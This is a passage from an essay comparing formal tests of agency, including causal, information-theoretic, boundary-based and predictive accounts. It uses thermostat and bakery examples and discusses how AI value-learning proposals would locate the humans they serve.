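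Soares replies that the market could have preferences over who owns what. Wentworth then describes two offers. The first takes a pepper from Alice and gives Bob two mushrooms. The second gives Alice three peppers and takes two mushrooms from Bob. Each offer makes one of them worse off, so the market rejects both, even though accepting both would leave Alice with two more peppers and Bob with as many mushrooms as before. Soares answers that sensible traders would accept both offers, and that Alice would then give Bob a pepper.

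This answer shows that a market of well-coordinated traders could be an agent, not that existing markets are. Soares agrees that many present-day optimizers are even worse at taking certain gains than at avoiding exploitation. In *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency*, Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond (2026) also judge groups by their behaviour, ascribing collective agency based on viewing a group's joint actions as rational and goal-directed. They are concerned that several simple AI agents might inadvertently form a collective agent with goals that none of them has.

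A market may maintain itself, since buyers attract sellers and sellers attract buyers. But testing this requires first deciding whether the traders are part of the market or part of its environment. Searching for a Markov blanket requires the same decision.

### The human control

An adult human passes all seven tests, though Kenton and colleagues note that people can be almost perfectly agentic in some contexts and as easy to manipulate as tools in others.

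MEG doesn't necessarily rank humans above thermostats, because a simple system that repeats itself can provide a great deal of evidence for a goal. A thermostat that makes 100 faultless decisions scores 69 nats in total, while someone who makes a single choice among 1,000 careers can score at most 6.9 nats.

### Why the verdicts differ

MEG gives the thermostat the maximum score, while the causal test rejects it, because the two tests use different evidence. MEG covers only normal conditions, in which the switch controls a heater. MacDermott and colleagues suggest running it under interventions as well. If the switch controls a cooler in half of the trials and a label shows which device is connected, an ordinary thermostat ignores the label, makes the right move half the time and scores 0. A person who operates the switch by hand can read the label and score 0.69. MEG and the causal test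 then agree about both the thermostat and the person.

Evidence also explains why the causal test and Flint's definition disagree about the thermostat in its room. Flint doesn't specify which disturbances a system must withstand. If these included reversing the effects of the system's actions, a room with an ordinary thermostat would no longer qualify, but a room with a person at the switch would qualify.

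Part of the disagreement about the thermostat comes from where its boundary is drawn, and Abel and colleagues point out that it could go in several places. On a workbench, with no heater or room, the thermostat fails both tests because it doesn't bring anything to 20 degrees. If the system includes the room and the designers, it passes both. The two tests give different results only when the system includes the heater and room but not the designers, and then the result depends on which disturbances are chosen.

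MEG uses a different baseline from the test by Orseau and colleagues. If MEG's baseline were the rule "switch on when it's cold" instead of a uniform guess, knowing the thermostat's goal would not improve predictions of its behavior, and its score would be 0. The river's score for taking the steeper channel would fall to 0 in the same way. Conversely, if the test by Orseau and colleagues compared the agent description only with a uniform guess, and keeping to the set temperature were the only candidate goal, ten faultless decisions would raise the thermostat's posterior to 0.99.

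Giving every test the same inputs would not settle disagreements about what agency is. Barandiaran and colleagues could accept every measurement of the thermostat and still deny that it is an agent, because it has nothing to gain or lose from its own behaviour. Filan, in *Bottle caps aren't optimisers*, calls agency "a mechanical fact about the workings of a system". On that view, even a complete record of what a system did might not show whether it is an agent, because different mechanisms can produce the same behaviour.

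Natural selection involves both kinds of disagreement. If everyone agreed to treat traits as its actions and offspring as its goal, the causal test and MEG would both give a positive result. But they would still conflict with the self-maintenance conditions, which natural selection fails because it is a process that happens to populations and has no body of its own to maintain.

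## Where one agent ends and how many there are

An adult human passes all seven tests, but a human consists of trillions of cells, may carry a phone and may belong to a firm. Suppose Ann runs a bakery with her partner Bob, and each morning she checks her phone to see which of two suppliers to visit. The agent could be one of Ann's cells, Ann herself, Ann with her phone, or the bakery. More than one of these answers might be right.

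### Tests that need a boundary first

The comparison of agent and device descriptions needs a list of inputs and outputs, and MEG needs a list of decisions. Someone has to draw a boundary before either test can run, so neither can find an agent that nobody thought of testing.

MEG can also give the maximum score to several overlapping systems. Suppose each supplier is the right one half the time, the phone always shows the right one, and Ann always goes there. If Ann is the system, the display is what she observes, and her MEG for reaching the right supplier is 0.69 nats. If Ann and the phone together are the system, the observation is the message the phone receives, and the score is again 0.69. If the phone is the system, its decision is which name to display, and it also scores 0.69, because Ann goes wherever it sends her. Adding these scores would count one success three times, but the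 formula gives no basis for choosing among the three systems.

The condition that Kagan and colleagues propose, a rule that changes with use, has a similar limitation. They classify a system by the highest-order process it contains, so if Ann meets the condition, the bakery and the combination of Ann and her oven do too. The condition is necessary for agency but not sufficient, so meeting it doesn't make the oven part of an agent, but it can't be used to find where Ann ends either. Kagan and colleagues acknowledge that boundaries are fuzzy when one system operates inside another.

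### Grouping decisions by their goals

The causal procedure of Kenton and colleagues determines which decisions belong to the same agent, without taking that grouping as an input. It gives a separate colour to each group of decisions and utilities connected by terminal edges, and the number of colours is the number of agents.

This count relies on Kenton and colleagues' assumption that each agent has exactly one such group. They assume this because no experiment could distinguish one agent with two unrelated concerns from two agents. If Ann sets prices to make a profit and picks films to enjoy her evenings, and neither choice affects the other goal, the procedure counts her as two agents.

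The opposite error occurs in an assistance game, a model in which a robot helps a human without being told what the human wants. In Kenton and colleagues' version, the human and the robot each make two decisions. The human knows the preference, and the robot bases its decisions on what it has seen the human do. All four decisions affect one utility, which they share. If an experimenter changes how that utility depends on their decisions, both adapt, so terminal edges run from the utility's mechanism to all four decision rules. The procedure therefore gives everything the same colour and returns one agent instead of two. Kenton and colleagues think the graph of mechanisms is correct and only the colouring is wrong.

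This matters because many developers want an AI to share a person's goals. The better they succeed, the less the procedure can separate the AI from the person, even though only the person's choices are evidence of what the person wants. Suppose the robot thinks Ann wants tea with probability 0.6, and brings her tea. If it treated its own action as the choice of an agent that knows Ann's preference and picks correctly 80% of the time, its confidence would rise to 0.86 without any new evidence.

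The merger could also mislead someone who uses the procedure to list the AI agents in a system. The robot would be left off the list if it had adopted Ann's goal. If it instead pursued a separate variable, such as Ann's recorded approval, the procedure would find two agents and the robot would be listed.

Kenton and colleagues suggest that a condition called sufficient recall might help detect when two agents have been merged into one. An agent meets this condition if its decision rules don't depend on one another in a loop. The merged agent in the assistance game fails it, because how the robot should respond when Ann reaches for a cup depends on what she means by it, and what she should reach for depends on how the robot will respond. A revised procedure could check for such loops.

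However, one person can also create such a loop alone. If Ann writes herself a coded note in the morning and has forgotten the code by evening, the best way to write the note depends on how she will read it, and the best way to read it depends on how she wrote it. The revised procedure might then count her as two agents. It would still count two partners as one agent if they took turns and each always knew everything the other knew, because their rules wouldn't form a loop.

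### Boundaries within boundaries

Markov blankets come closer to the ordinary idea of an edge, but a single person can have many of them. In *How to determine the boundaries of the mind*, Kirchhoff and Kiverstein (2019) use blankets to address the extended mind debate, over whether things outside the body, such as a notebook or a phone, can be part of someone's mind. They conclude that the mind's boundary is nested and multiscale, and sometimes includes items from the environment. On this view, an observer doesn't have to choose between Ann and Ann with her phone.

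Andrew Critch's definition of a living system in *«Boundaries», Part 3a* requires more than a Markov blanket. A living system is a part of the world with an inside, called the viscera, and a boundary that approximately separates the viscera from the environment. The boundary has active and passive features, which correspond to Friston's active and sensory states. The boundary and viscera must also make decisions that maintain all these properties.

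Critch measures how well a boundary separates the two sides. If $V$ stands for the viscera, $A$ and $P$ for the active and passive parts of the boundary, and $E$ for the environment, the leakage inwards at step $t$ is

$$I\big((V_{t+1},A_{t+1});\,E_t\mid V_t,A_t,P_t\big)$$

He combines the leakage at all steps into one figure, for example by averaging, and calls the result infiltration. Exfiltration is the same measure for leakage outwards. Suppose Ann has a pacemaker that receives a random one-bit radio signal every minute and changes its state accordingly. The infiltration is 1 bit per minute if an observer counts the whole pacemaker as viscera, but zero if the observer counts its receiver as part of the passive boundary, like Ann's eyes. An observer can therefore use the measure to detect a badly drawn boundary.

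Measuring infiltration doesn't determine which of two good boundaries to use. The phone's display can reach Ann through her eyes, and the network can reach Ann and her phone through the antenna, so Ann alone and Ann with her phone could both have zero infiltration. The result also depends on which histories the observer considers. If nobody sends the pacemaker a signal in any of those histories, the infiltration is zero wherever the observer puts the receiver.

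Critch's examples of boundaries include cell membranes, fences and national borders, and he avoids the word "agent" because living systems are often not very agentic. In another of his examples, two single-celled paramecia open their boundaries to exchange DNA. If each opens up according to its own decision rule, he counts this as a boundary crossing but not a violation. Whether there are still two systems during the exchange presumably depends on how much leakage an observer would still count as approximate separation.

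The self-maintenance conditions do exclude the phone, because Ann's body doesn't produce it. But they allow one agent to be inside another. A person satisfies the conditions, and so may one of their immune cells, which rebuilds its own membrane and crawls after bacteria.

### Counting agents in a small bakery

A simple model of the bakery shows how much the counts can differ. Ann sets a high or a low price, and Bob bakes a lot or a little. Both care only about the bakery's profit, and they revise their settings every evening based on it. Each partner's brain has just two units, which are both on for one setting and both off for the other. During the day, each unit copies the other unit in the same brain at every step, so the setting persists. All four combinations of settings are equally common.

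| Counting rule | Count | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| Causal colouring | 1 | The partnership |
| Integrated information above zero | 2 | Ann and Bob |
| Colonial individuality above zero | 7 | Every group that contains both of Ann's units or both of Bob's |
| Organismal individuality above zero | 15 | Every possible group of units |

The causal procedure finds one agent because the same profit shapes both partners' rules. If each partner cared only about separate pay for their own work, the procedure would find two agents, but the other three counts would stay the same.

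Integrated information measures how much difference it makes to cut a system at its weakest point. Cutting between Ann's two units makes a difference because each determines what the other does next. During the day, cutting between Ann and Bob makes no difference, so the partnership has zero integrated information.

Every group has some organismal individuality, even a pair made up of one unit from Ann and one from Bob, because no unit changes during the day. A single unit has no colonial individuality, because its state can already be inferred from its partner's.

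Krakauer and colleagues' method of adding variables until the score stops rising works with only one of these scores, colonial individuality. Suppose the search starts from one of Ann's units and adds one unit at a time. With colonial individuality, it correctly stops at Ann's two units. With organismal individuality, adding her other unit leaves the score at 1 bit, while adding one of Bob's raises it to 2 bits.

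### The exclusion principle and its price

If Ann and Bob talked all day, the bakery as a whole might also have some integrated information, which would make three overlapping candidates. Integrated information theory has a rule for such cases, called the exclusion principle. The theory is about consciousness, but researchers could add the same rule to any graded test of agency.

Marshall, Grasso and colleagues (2022), in *System Integrated Information*, explain how the rule works. For every way of cutting a candidate system $S$ into parts, they calculate how much the cut weakens what the system's present state specifies about its own past and its own future, and take the smaller of the two losses. They then find the weakest cut, allowing for the fact that some cuts sever more possible connections than others. The loss at that cut is the system's integrated information, $\varphi_s$. The winner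 is

$$S^*=\underset{S}{\operatorname{argmax}}\ \varphi_s(S)$$

Every candidate that overlaps with the winner drops out, and the search continues among the remaining units. If two overlapping candidates tie for first place, both drop out. *Integrated information theory (IIT) 4.0* (2022) describes the result as a set of systems that don't overlap and together cover everything.

The rule gives a definite count, but small differences in score can change it, so whether Ann is an agent can depend on how well organised her workplace is. Suppose Ann scores 5, Bob 4 and the bakery 3. Ann wins, the bakery drops out, and Bob wins the next round, so there are two agents. If closer cooperation raises the bakery's score to 6, the bakery is the only agent, even if Ann's and Bob's scores haven't changed. If the bakery scores exactly 5, it ties with Ann, both drop out, and Bob is the only agent.

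The calculation is also extremely demanding. Eight units form 255 possible groups, and each group can be cut in many ways. *Existence of an infinite family of substrates satisfying all the postulates* (Mayeux, 2026) puts the limit for exact evaluation at roughly a dozen units, far too few for a brain.

Mayeux avoids this limit by proving a result for rings of any size, with every step checked by computer. Each unit in the ring switches on if an odd number of units are on among itself and its next two neighbours clockwise. If the number of units is at least eight and not a multiple of three, the whole ring always scores more than 4 and every smaller group scores less than 4. Under the exclusion principle, the ring therefore counts as one system. By contrast, if all states of an eight-unit ring are equally likely, at least 41 groups have an organismal individuality of 1 bit or more: the whole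 ring and the 40 unbroken stretches of three to seven units.

The ring is a reason not to use integrated information itself to find agents. The measure selects a single system with a very clear boundary, but that system has no sensors, nothing outside it to act on and no apparent goal.

### Agents made of agents

Other researchers accept that agents can contain agents and try to explain how the levels fit together. *Hierarchical Agency* asks for a theory in which the whole is the same type of object as its parts. A model in which agents vote and produce a contract would not qualify, because a contract isn't an agent. A theory that met the requirement would be scale-free, meaning it would apply in the same way to cells, people and firms.

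Watson (2023), in *Agency, Goal-Directed Behavior, and Part-Whole Relationships in Biological Systems*, compares the agency of a whole with that of its parts. For Watson, a whole is more agential than its parts if its organization lets them achieve their own goals better than they otherwise could. Suppose Ann and Bob each earn 1 a day if both use an old recipe, 2 if both use a new one, and nothing if they use different ones. If both start with the old recipe, neither gains by switching alone, so both keep using it. If they have learned to rely on each other, one can switch first and the other can follow the next day. They earn nothing on the first day, but their daily total then rises from 2 to 4. Watson regards this kind of delayed gratification as the mark of goal-directed behaviour.

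A system can acquire such an organization without a designer or an overall reward. Watson describes simulated networks that settle into one stable state after another as random shocks disturb them. A network tends to reach better states from a wider range of starting points, so it visits them more often. If connections slowly strengthen between units that are often active together, the network becomes even more likely to reach the better states, including some it has never visited.

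On this account, an organism can be more agential than its cells. If a cell's goal is to survive and reproduce, the body helps it do so, since single-celled organisms don't normally form colonies of tens of trillions that live on land for decades. Watson accepts that the result depends on how we define the parts and their goals. If Ann's goal were to preserve the old recipe, the switch would count against the partnership. A firm that met its targets by exhausting its staff would be no more agential than they are, however effectively it pursued profit.

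*Mind Everywhere* would probably judge that firm differently. It counts a cell, a person or a social group as an agent to the extent that its parts work together well enough to achieve the goals of the whole. Those goals differ from the parts' own in scale or in the kind of problem involved, and the parts don't have to benefit.

Lee, Kondor and Ngo (2025), in *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks*, prove several theorems about when every part benefits. They represent an agent as a probability distribution over outcomes, where more probable outcomes are the ones it favours. An agent's welfare from an outcome is the logarithm of the probability it gives that outcome. Agents $P_1,\dots,P_n$ with weights $\beta_i$ that add up to 1 combine into

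$$P(o)=\frac{1}{Z}\prod_{i}P_i(o)^{\beta_i}$$

where $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. Member $i$ benefits if its expected welfare is higher under $P$ than under its own distribution. Lee and colleagues chose this rule partly because many neural networks add up scores for each outcome before converting them into probabilities, which has the same effect as multiplying distributions.

If there are only two possible outcomes, two agents with different distributions can't both benefit from forming a composite. The composite's probabilities lie between theirs, and an agent gains only if its favourite outcome becomes more probable. Both lose if they have different favourites, and if they share a favourite, the one that favours it more strongly loses.

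With three or more outcomes, everyone can gain. Suppose Ann gives bread, cakes and pies probabilities of 0.9, 0.08 and 0.02, while Bob gives them 0.9, 0.02 and 0.08. With equal weights, the composite gives them about 0.918, 0.041 and 0.041. Ann's expected welfare rises from −0.375 to −0.360, and so does Bob's, because the composite puts more weight on the bread they both favour. If they averaged their probabilities instead, each one's expected welfare would fall to −0.417. Lee and colleagues prove that averaging can never make some members better off without making others worse off.

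Even with three or more outcomes, some groups can't combine in a way that benefits every member, whatever positive weights they use. Lee and colleagues show that an agent can also gain from joining a group while one of its own subagents loses, as when a merger helps a firm but harms one of its departments.

These theorems don't determine how many agents there are. Lee and colleagues prove that any agent in their framework can be split into any number of distinct subagents that combine to give the same distribution. An observer who knows only the bakery's overall distribution therefore can't tell whether it has two partners or twenty. Requiring every subagent to benefit rules out splitting an agent into near-copies of itself, but it doesn't determine a single correct division.

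Lee and colleagues also apply the framework to language models, where the subagents might be personas. If developers strengthen a helpful persona while the model's overall distribution stays nearly the same, something else must offset the change, and under certain conditions this requires an opposing persona to gain weight too. They stress that the personas are components of a probability model and need not correspond to identifiable parts of a network. The framework assumes agency from the start. By its definition, a loaded die that lands on six half the time would be an agent that favours sixes, because it too has a probability distribution.

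## Whether a much better predictor would see humans as devices

People mostly predict one another's behaviour from their goals because they lack better information. An observer who could predict Ann's trip to the supplier from the state of her brain might not need to consider her goals. If a system is an agent only when goals give the best predictions of its behaviour, this observer would have to classify Ann as a device.

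### Nozick's Martians

The philosopher Robert Nozick objected to Dennett that a much better predictor would not need to treat people as having beliefs. In *True Believers*, Dennett describes Nozick's Martians, super-physicists who understand people as thoroughly as an engineer understands a thermostat. They can predict the closing Dow Jones average days ahead by tracking particles, without ascribing a belief or desire to anyone. If people have beliefs only because other people need to treat them as having beliefs, then people would have none from the Martians' point of view.

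Dennett answers that the Martians would miss a pattern that is objectively there. When a stockbroker orders 500 shares in General Motors, the Martians foresee every movement of his fingers as he dials. But he could have placed the order in countless other ways with the same effect on the market, and someone who follows only the particles doesn't see what those ways have in common. Dennett adds that because the Martians make theories and communicate, they have to think of themselves as having beliefs and desires, and so must at least have those concepts.

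This answer shows that goals describe something real, but not that they give the best predictions. In *Real Patterns*, Dennett (1991) counts a pattern in some data as real if some description of the data is shorter than a complete list, whether or not anyone has found it. Suppose Jones and Brown bet on the next item in a series. Jones uses a simple pattern and accepts many errors, while Brown uses a complicated one and makes fewer. Both can get rich, so both patterns are real, even though Brown's predicts better.

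Dennett's other example is a chess computer built inside the Game of Life from a pattern of about $10^{13}$ cells. One simple rule predicts every cell perfectly, but predicting the computer's moves takes far less work if we ask what a good chess player would do next. By this standard, humans would still have goals even if a physical theory predicted their behavior perfectly.

McGregor and colleagues similarly treat a mechanism and a goal as two explanations of the same behaviour, not as competing hypotheses. On their view, no amount of data could change a human's classification from agent to device. Orseau and colleagues' test does treat the two descriptions as competing hypotheses, so Martians using it could see Dennett's pattern and still classify humans as devices.

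### Ten billion actions

A rough calculation shows when this would happen. Suppose the observer allows only a limited class of agents, which pursue fixed goals and slip at random. Suppose also that a mechanistic model of a person takes $10^9$ more bits to state than the best goal model, but predicts each action better by 0.1 bit on average. (These figures are only illustrative.) If every extra bit of description halves a model's prior weight, then after $n$ actions

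$$\log_2\frac{P(\text{agent}\mid\text{record})}{P(\text{device}\mid\text{record})}\approx 10^9-0.1\,n$$

The verdict changes to "device" after $10^{10}$ actions. At one action per second, a person would take about 2.5 billion actions in an 80-year life, and the goal model would still be ahead by 750 million bits. But ten million people acting at that rate would together take $10^{10}$ actions in less than 17 minutes.

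Pooling people's actions helps only if one mechanistic model fits everyone. If each person's brain took a further $10^7$ bits to describe, each person would have to contribute more than $10^8$ actions, or about three years' worth, however many people took part. But Martians who already knew human biology and had scanned the person's brain would not have to count this information again, so they could classify the person as a device almost from the start.

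### Universal priors on both sides

Orseau and colleagues also consider much larger classes of rules and goals. The device mixture could include every computable rule, weighted by a version of Solomonoff's prior, in which a rule's weight halves for each additional bit in its program. The agent mixture could include every computable goal, weighted in the same way.

The device mixture then contains a program that takes any goal and works out the best action. Orseau and colleagues call it an interpreter, and point out that describing an agent as a device never costs more than the length of this interpreter. The reverse also holds, because an agent can have the goal of imitating a device. If each translation takes 200 bits, then

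$$2^{-200}\lesssim\frac{M_g}{M_d}\lesssim 2^{200}$$

(The lower limit leaves out a small penalty, because the agent mixture always allows for slips. For a deterministic device, the penalty is about 33 bits after $10^{10}$ actions.)

In the example of the $10^{10}$ actions, the verdict still changes, but the odds no longer reflect a difference of a billion bits. Early on, the best device description is the interpreter plus the person's goal, which is 200 bits longer than the goal alone. Later, the best agent description is an agent whose goal is to do whatever the mechanistic model does, which is about 200 bits longer than that model. The size of the lead depends on how long the translations are in the observer's programming language and has little to do with the person. In a language with a built-in instruction for planning, the agent description would have almost no early lead.

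The invariance theorem limits how much the language can matter. *The Algorithmic Regulator* (2025) explains that switching languages changes the length of the shortest description by at most a constant number of bits, which multiplies probabilities by at most a constant factor. *Approximate Solomonoff Induction* (2026) shows that if description lengths in two languages never differ by more than $c$ bits, the prior weights the languages give to a hypothesis differ by a factor of at most $4^c$, which is already about a million when $c$ is only 10.

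*A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) argues that the choice of language matters only for short sequences of data, because predictions become independent of it as the data grow. This is a good defence of the prior for predicting what someone will do next, but it doesn't help decide whether they are an agent. Once both mixtures predict a person equally well, further actions stop changing the odds between them, which stay at a value that depends on the language.

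An observer could try to choose a natural programming language. *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (2022) contrasts a natural machine, for which a string of zeros is simplest, with a "gruesome" one, for which a string that switches from zeros to ones is simpler. The observer could require that a short program can translate the chosen language into some reference language, but *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) objects that someone then has to choose the reference language.

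The problem is worse if the agents themselves are universal reasoners. Orseau and colleagues note that using Solomonoff's prior for goals would mean "inverting" AIXI, a theoretical agent that acts optimally under a universal prior over environments. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) shows that a bad choice of language can make AIXI misbehave drastically, and *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* concludes that AIXI can have no invariance theorem. The observer's language would therefore affect what an agent with a given goal is supposed to do, as well as how probable that goal is.

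### Charging for computation

Orseau and colleagues' alternative is a speed prior, which penalises devices for running time as well as length. Working out the best action can take a long time, so describing an agent as a device incurs a larger penalty. The invariance theorem is much weaker under this prior.

The agent mixture has no time penalty for planning, so an observer could avoid the time penalty on a slow device by redescribing it as an agent that wants to act like that device. This is why Orseau and colleagues worry that everything may look like an agent. Doubling the length penalty on goals would add a billion bits to the penalty for a goal that contained a billion-bit mechanistic model, but only 50 bits for a 50-bit goal. It would also make people with complicated preferences look less like agents, adding a million bits to the penalty for someone whose real goals took a million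 bits to describe.

A speed prior may delay the Martians' conclusion that humans are devices only briefly. If the prior divides a device's weight by the number of steps the device takes to run, a simulation of a person that takes $10^{30}$ steps loses about 100 bits, which it makes up in another thousand actions. A strict limit on computation has a much larger effect, because an observer that can't run the simulation has to leave it out of the comparison. The person then remains an agent for that observer however long the record gets.

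### Tests that don't depend on the observer's power

Several other tests don't depend on how well the observer predicts. The causal test of Kenton and colleagues depends on whether a person would adapt if their actions had different effects, which is a fact about that person. The Martians could calculate the answer from physics, and the test would give them the same verdict if they used the same variables. Self-maintenance doesn't depend on the observer's abilities either, since Ann's cells rebuild their membranes regardless of who observes them.

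MEG also doesn't depend on the observer once the policy, boundary, goal and options are fixed, because its baseline is always a uniform guess. If knowing Ann's goal saves 2 bits per choice compared with guessing, it still saves 2 bits when the Martians can save 2.1. Optimization power does depend on the observer if its baseline is what that observer would have expected without the system.

### Predictable outcomes and unpredictable actions

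In *Vingean Agency*, Demski describes a kind of agency that depends on the observer's limits. In the example, Bob thinks Alice knows everything he knows and perhaps more, and that she pursues her goals effectively. He can predict that her actions will serve her goals without knowing what those actions will be. Demski names this kind of agency after Vernor Vinge, who discussed how hard it is to predict agents smarter than oneself.

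Suppose a friend is driving to the airport and could take any of 1,000 equally likely routes. An observer who knows only the destination has about 10 bits of uncertainty about the route. An observer who can predict every turn has none, so for them the friend has no Vingean agency.

Demski suggests that agency might be Vingean agency from some perspective. He understands how ants find the food in his house, so from his perspective they have very little Vingean agency. But he can easily take a more naive view, and usually does, because it takes less effort to assume that ants will find the food.

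*Meaning and Agency*, also by Demski, makes the idea more formal. In a simple version, Alice regards Bob as an agent with utility function $U$ if, for every option $a$ that he might choose,

$$\underset{a'\in A}{\operatorname{argmax}}\ \mathbb{E}\big[U(\omega,a')\mid\text{Bob chooses }a\big]=a$$

Here $A$ is the set of options, $\omega$ is the state of the world, and the expectation uses Alice's beliefs. The formula means that if Alice had Bob's goal and learned what he had chosen, she would choose the same.

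Someone with no idea where the cheese is would copy the mouse that goes to it 80% of the time, so for them the mouse counts as an agent. Someone with a detector that is right 90% of the time would ignore the mouse whenever the two disagreed, because the odds would be 9 to 4 in favour of the detector. For that observer, the mouse isn't an agent. Similarly, Martians who knew better than Ann how to run her bakery wouldn't count her as an agent.

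One commenter objects that children are clearly agents, even though he does everything more competently than they do. Demski replies that children often surprise him while pursuing their own goals, and that an observer can detect agency in other cases by judging from perspectives with less time, memory or data. The Martians could detect human agency this way too. But someone who couldn't feel the temperature would copy a thermostat when it turned on the heating, so the thermostat also passes the test. To exclude it, Demski would have to say how limited a perspective may be.

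*Relative Abstracted Agency* proposes measuring agency by degree. It divides the value to the observer of learning one bit about a system's utility function by the value of learning one bit about its physical state. The ratio should be below 1 for a rock and above 1 for a superintelligent AI. But neither bit would improve the predictions of Martians who can already predict everything a person does, so for them the ratio could be 0/0. The discussion also raises the question of how to separate the two kinds of information. This is a serious difficulty when the system is a human, because facts about what a person wants are presumably also facts about their brain.

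### Better goal models

The figure of $10^{10}$ actions assumes a crude goal model, and with a better one the verdict would change later. Suppose a person makes mistakes in 1% of choices when rested and 20% when tired, and is tired half the time. A model with a single error rate of 10.5% needs 0.083 more bits per action than one with a separate rate for each state. If adding tiredness to the model takes 1,000 bits, the addition saves more bits than it uses after about 12,000 actions. If it cut the mechanistic model's lead from 0.1 to 0.017 bits per action, the verdict would change after about 60 billion actions instead of 10 billion.

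Adding more biases to the goal model could narrow the gap further. But with enough corrections, it would become a mechanistic model that includes a goal, and the choice between "agent" and "device" would matter less.

Limited computing power is another reason to keep using goals. Dennett points out in *Real Patterns* that we can easily predict that someone will duck if we throw a brick at them, but that tracing the photons to their eyes and the signals through their nerves is intractable. A commenter on *Vingean Agency* compares agency to Archimedes' principle, which remains a good explanation of why a balloon rises even if someone can calculate the path of every molecule. Demski replies that the connection between a balloon's temperature and its atoms only makes sense if we account for uncertainty, and he suspects that the same is true of agency. The comparison supports using goals as an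 explanation, but a test based on the best available prediction could still give a different result when the observer gets a faster computer.

A more promising reply is that the best predictor would probably still use goals. Suppose a model has to predict Ann in 1,000 kinds of situation. Storing a separate 100-bit habit for each would take 100,000 bits. A 500-bit goal and a 200-bit planner would take only 700, so the model could add many corrections and still be shorter. With a universal prior, the goal and planner together can also count as a device, so classifying Ann as a device doesn't show that the observer has stopped using goals.

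But a complete simulation of Ann's brain might not contain a separate part for her goal. The philosopher Jerry Fodor held that beliefs are real only if the pattern we see in behaviour matches a pattern of structures in the brain. Dennett disagrees, because that pattern in behaviour could be the combined effect of many small processes. If he is right, the Martians might have to find Ann's goal by changing the effects of her actions in the simulation and seeing how she adapts.

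Existing models of human behaviour don't settle whether a much better predictor would represent humans as devices. In the reversal task from *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind*, Centaur, the model trained to imitate people, switched options less readily than it should have if it represented people as trying to get the reward. This suggests that training a model to imitate people doesn't guarantee that it learns a reusable representation of their goals, but a single task is weak evidence about what a much better predictor would learn. A stronger test would alter one internal component of such a model and check whether its predictions change, across many tasks, as they would for a person with a different goal.

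## What the disagreement means for an AI learning human values

In two proposals, an AI runs a formal test on its world model to find the agents whose preferences it should serve. Oesterheld's proposal covers every agent that will ever exist, while in one by Vanessa Kosoy, who works on a mathematical theory of agents, the AI looks for a single user.

### The welfare of every structure

Oesterheld wants a precise statement of preference utilitarianism, the view that the best outcome is the one that best satisfies preferences overall. In a cellular automaton, the calculation has four steps:

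1. Take every finite set of cells at every time step. Such a set, together with the states of its cells, is a structure.
2. For each structure and each utility function $u$, use Bayes' rule to find the probability that $u$ is the structure's goal. The likelihood is the probability that a roughly rational agent would choose this structure if it wanted to maximise $u$. The prior can favour simple goals.
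3. Average the values that the utility functions give to the world's whole history $h$, weighted by these probabilities. This is the structure's welfare.
4. Add up the welfare of all structures at all time steps $i$:

$$\sum_i\ \sum_{\text{str at } i}\ \sum_u P(u\mid \text{str at } i)\,u(h)$$

Oesterheld's method has no cut-off between agents and other things, and no step that picks out humans. It relies on meaningless structures receiving only indifferent utility functions, but Bayes' rule doesn't guarantee this. If a heap of sand is an equally likely choice under every goal, the posterior over its goals is the same as the prior. Opposite goals then cancel out only if the prior weights them equally. Suppose the prior probability of one simple goal is 0.000001 higher than that of its opposite. A billion heaps of sand would then add as much net weight to that goal as a thousand people who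 wanted nothing else.

The sum also counts each person many times, because structures overlap. If ten cells at the edge of a body don't affect the inferred goals, the same person appears as 1,024 structures at every time step. Oesterheld warns that trivial agents with trivial preferences could dominate the comparison between histories, and that this is hard to check because nobody can compute the sum.

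### Kosoy's search for a user

Kosoy's proposal was originally called PreDCA, for "precursor detection, classification and assistance". The AI considers many hypotheses about the universe and goes through the same steps for each.

The AI first works out which programs the universe is running by checking whether the physical world would be different if a program had a different output. For example, if a robot would have turned left instead of right had a program's output been different, the universe is running that program. On this view, a person is also a program.

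Next, the AI scores how agent-like each program's policy $\pi$ is. Kosoy (2023), in *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda*, proposes the score

$$g(\pi)=\sup_{U,M}\Big(\min_{\pi'\text{ at least as good as }\pi}K(\pi')-K(U,M)\Big)$$

$K$ is the length of the shortest program that produces something, $U$ is a goal, and $M$ is the agent's initial beliefs. The supremum is effectively the maximum over all goals and beliefs. Suppose a person's goal and beliefs take 1,000 bits to describe, and no policy shorter than 50,000 bits would achieve the goal as well. The score is then at least 49,000. A goal that merely restates the policy gives a score near zero, because it takes about as many bits to describe as the policy. A policy's score can't exceed its length in bits, so a thermostat with a 20-bit rule scores at most 20.

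A commenter objects that a very capable agent might get a low score, because a program that searches for the best action can also be short. Kosoy agrees and regards the formula as a toy model that should eventually account for computing time.

A high score doesn't show that an agent is human. In the original version, the AI looks for precursors, meaning agents that could have acted in a way that prevented the AI from existing. These include the engineer who built it and the engineer's parents. The AI then uses the precursors' scores, their computing resources and a rough model from neuroscience to pick out the humans.

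The later version in *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* relies on a tight causal loop between the AI and its user. The AI starts up in a room with the user, who can read everything on its screen while it watches them through a camera. No other agent has such close contact with it. The AI discards any hypothesis that contains no such user or more than one. Under each remaining hypothesis, it infers the user's goal from the policy they followed before it could influence them. It then chooses the actions that best serve the user's goal, averaged over these hypotheses.

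Kosoy notes that the threshold for agency must be right and the room must contain no other agents. Otherwise, the result could be "the AI version of 'The Fly'", a film in which a scientist's teleporter merges him with an insect. For instance, if a test counted a thermostat as an agent, the AI might find two candidates and discard the correct hypothesis.

*A short critique of Vanessa Kosoy's PreDCA* objects that the first step doesn't really detect which programs are running. Suppose one program tries to prove that a set of axioms is consistent and another tries to prove that it isn't. If one succeeds, the other must fail, so changing the output of either would change the world even if only one of them is running. The AI could therefore list programs that aren't running.

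The critique also notes that the framework lets the AI value computations only positively, so it could never prefer that a computation not happen, even a simulation of suffering. In *Infra-Bayesian physicalism*, Kosoy calls this apparent conflict with human preferences the strongest objection to the framework. A later note in *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* reports a "seemingly satisfactory solution".

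### Pointing at humans

Developers could instead show an AI examples of humans, or use the concept of "human" that it has already learned. Either method would probably include newborns, because people call them human however they score on a test of agency. But examples can be ambiguous. Kosoy asks whether an AI that receives signals from sensors on someone's muscles would learn to refer to the muscles or to the sensors.

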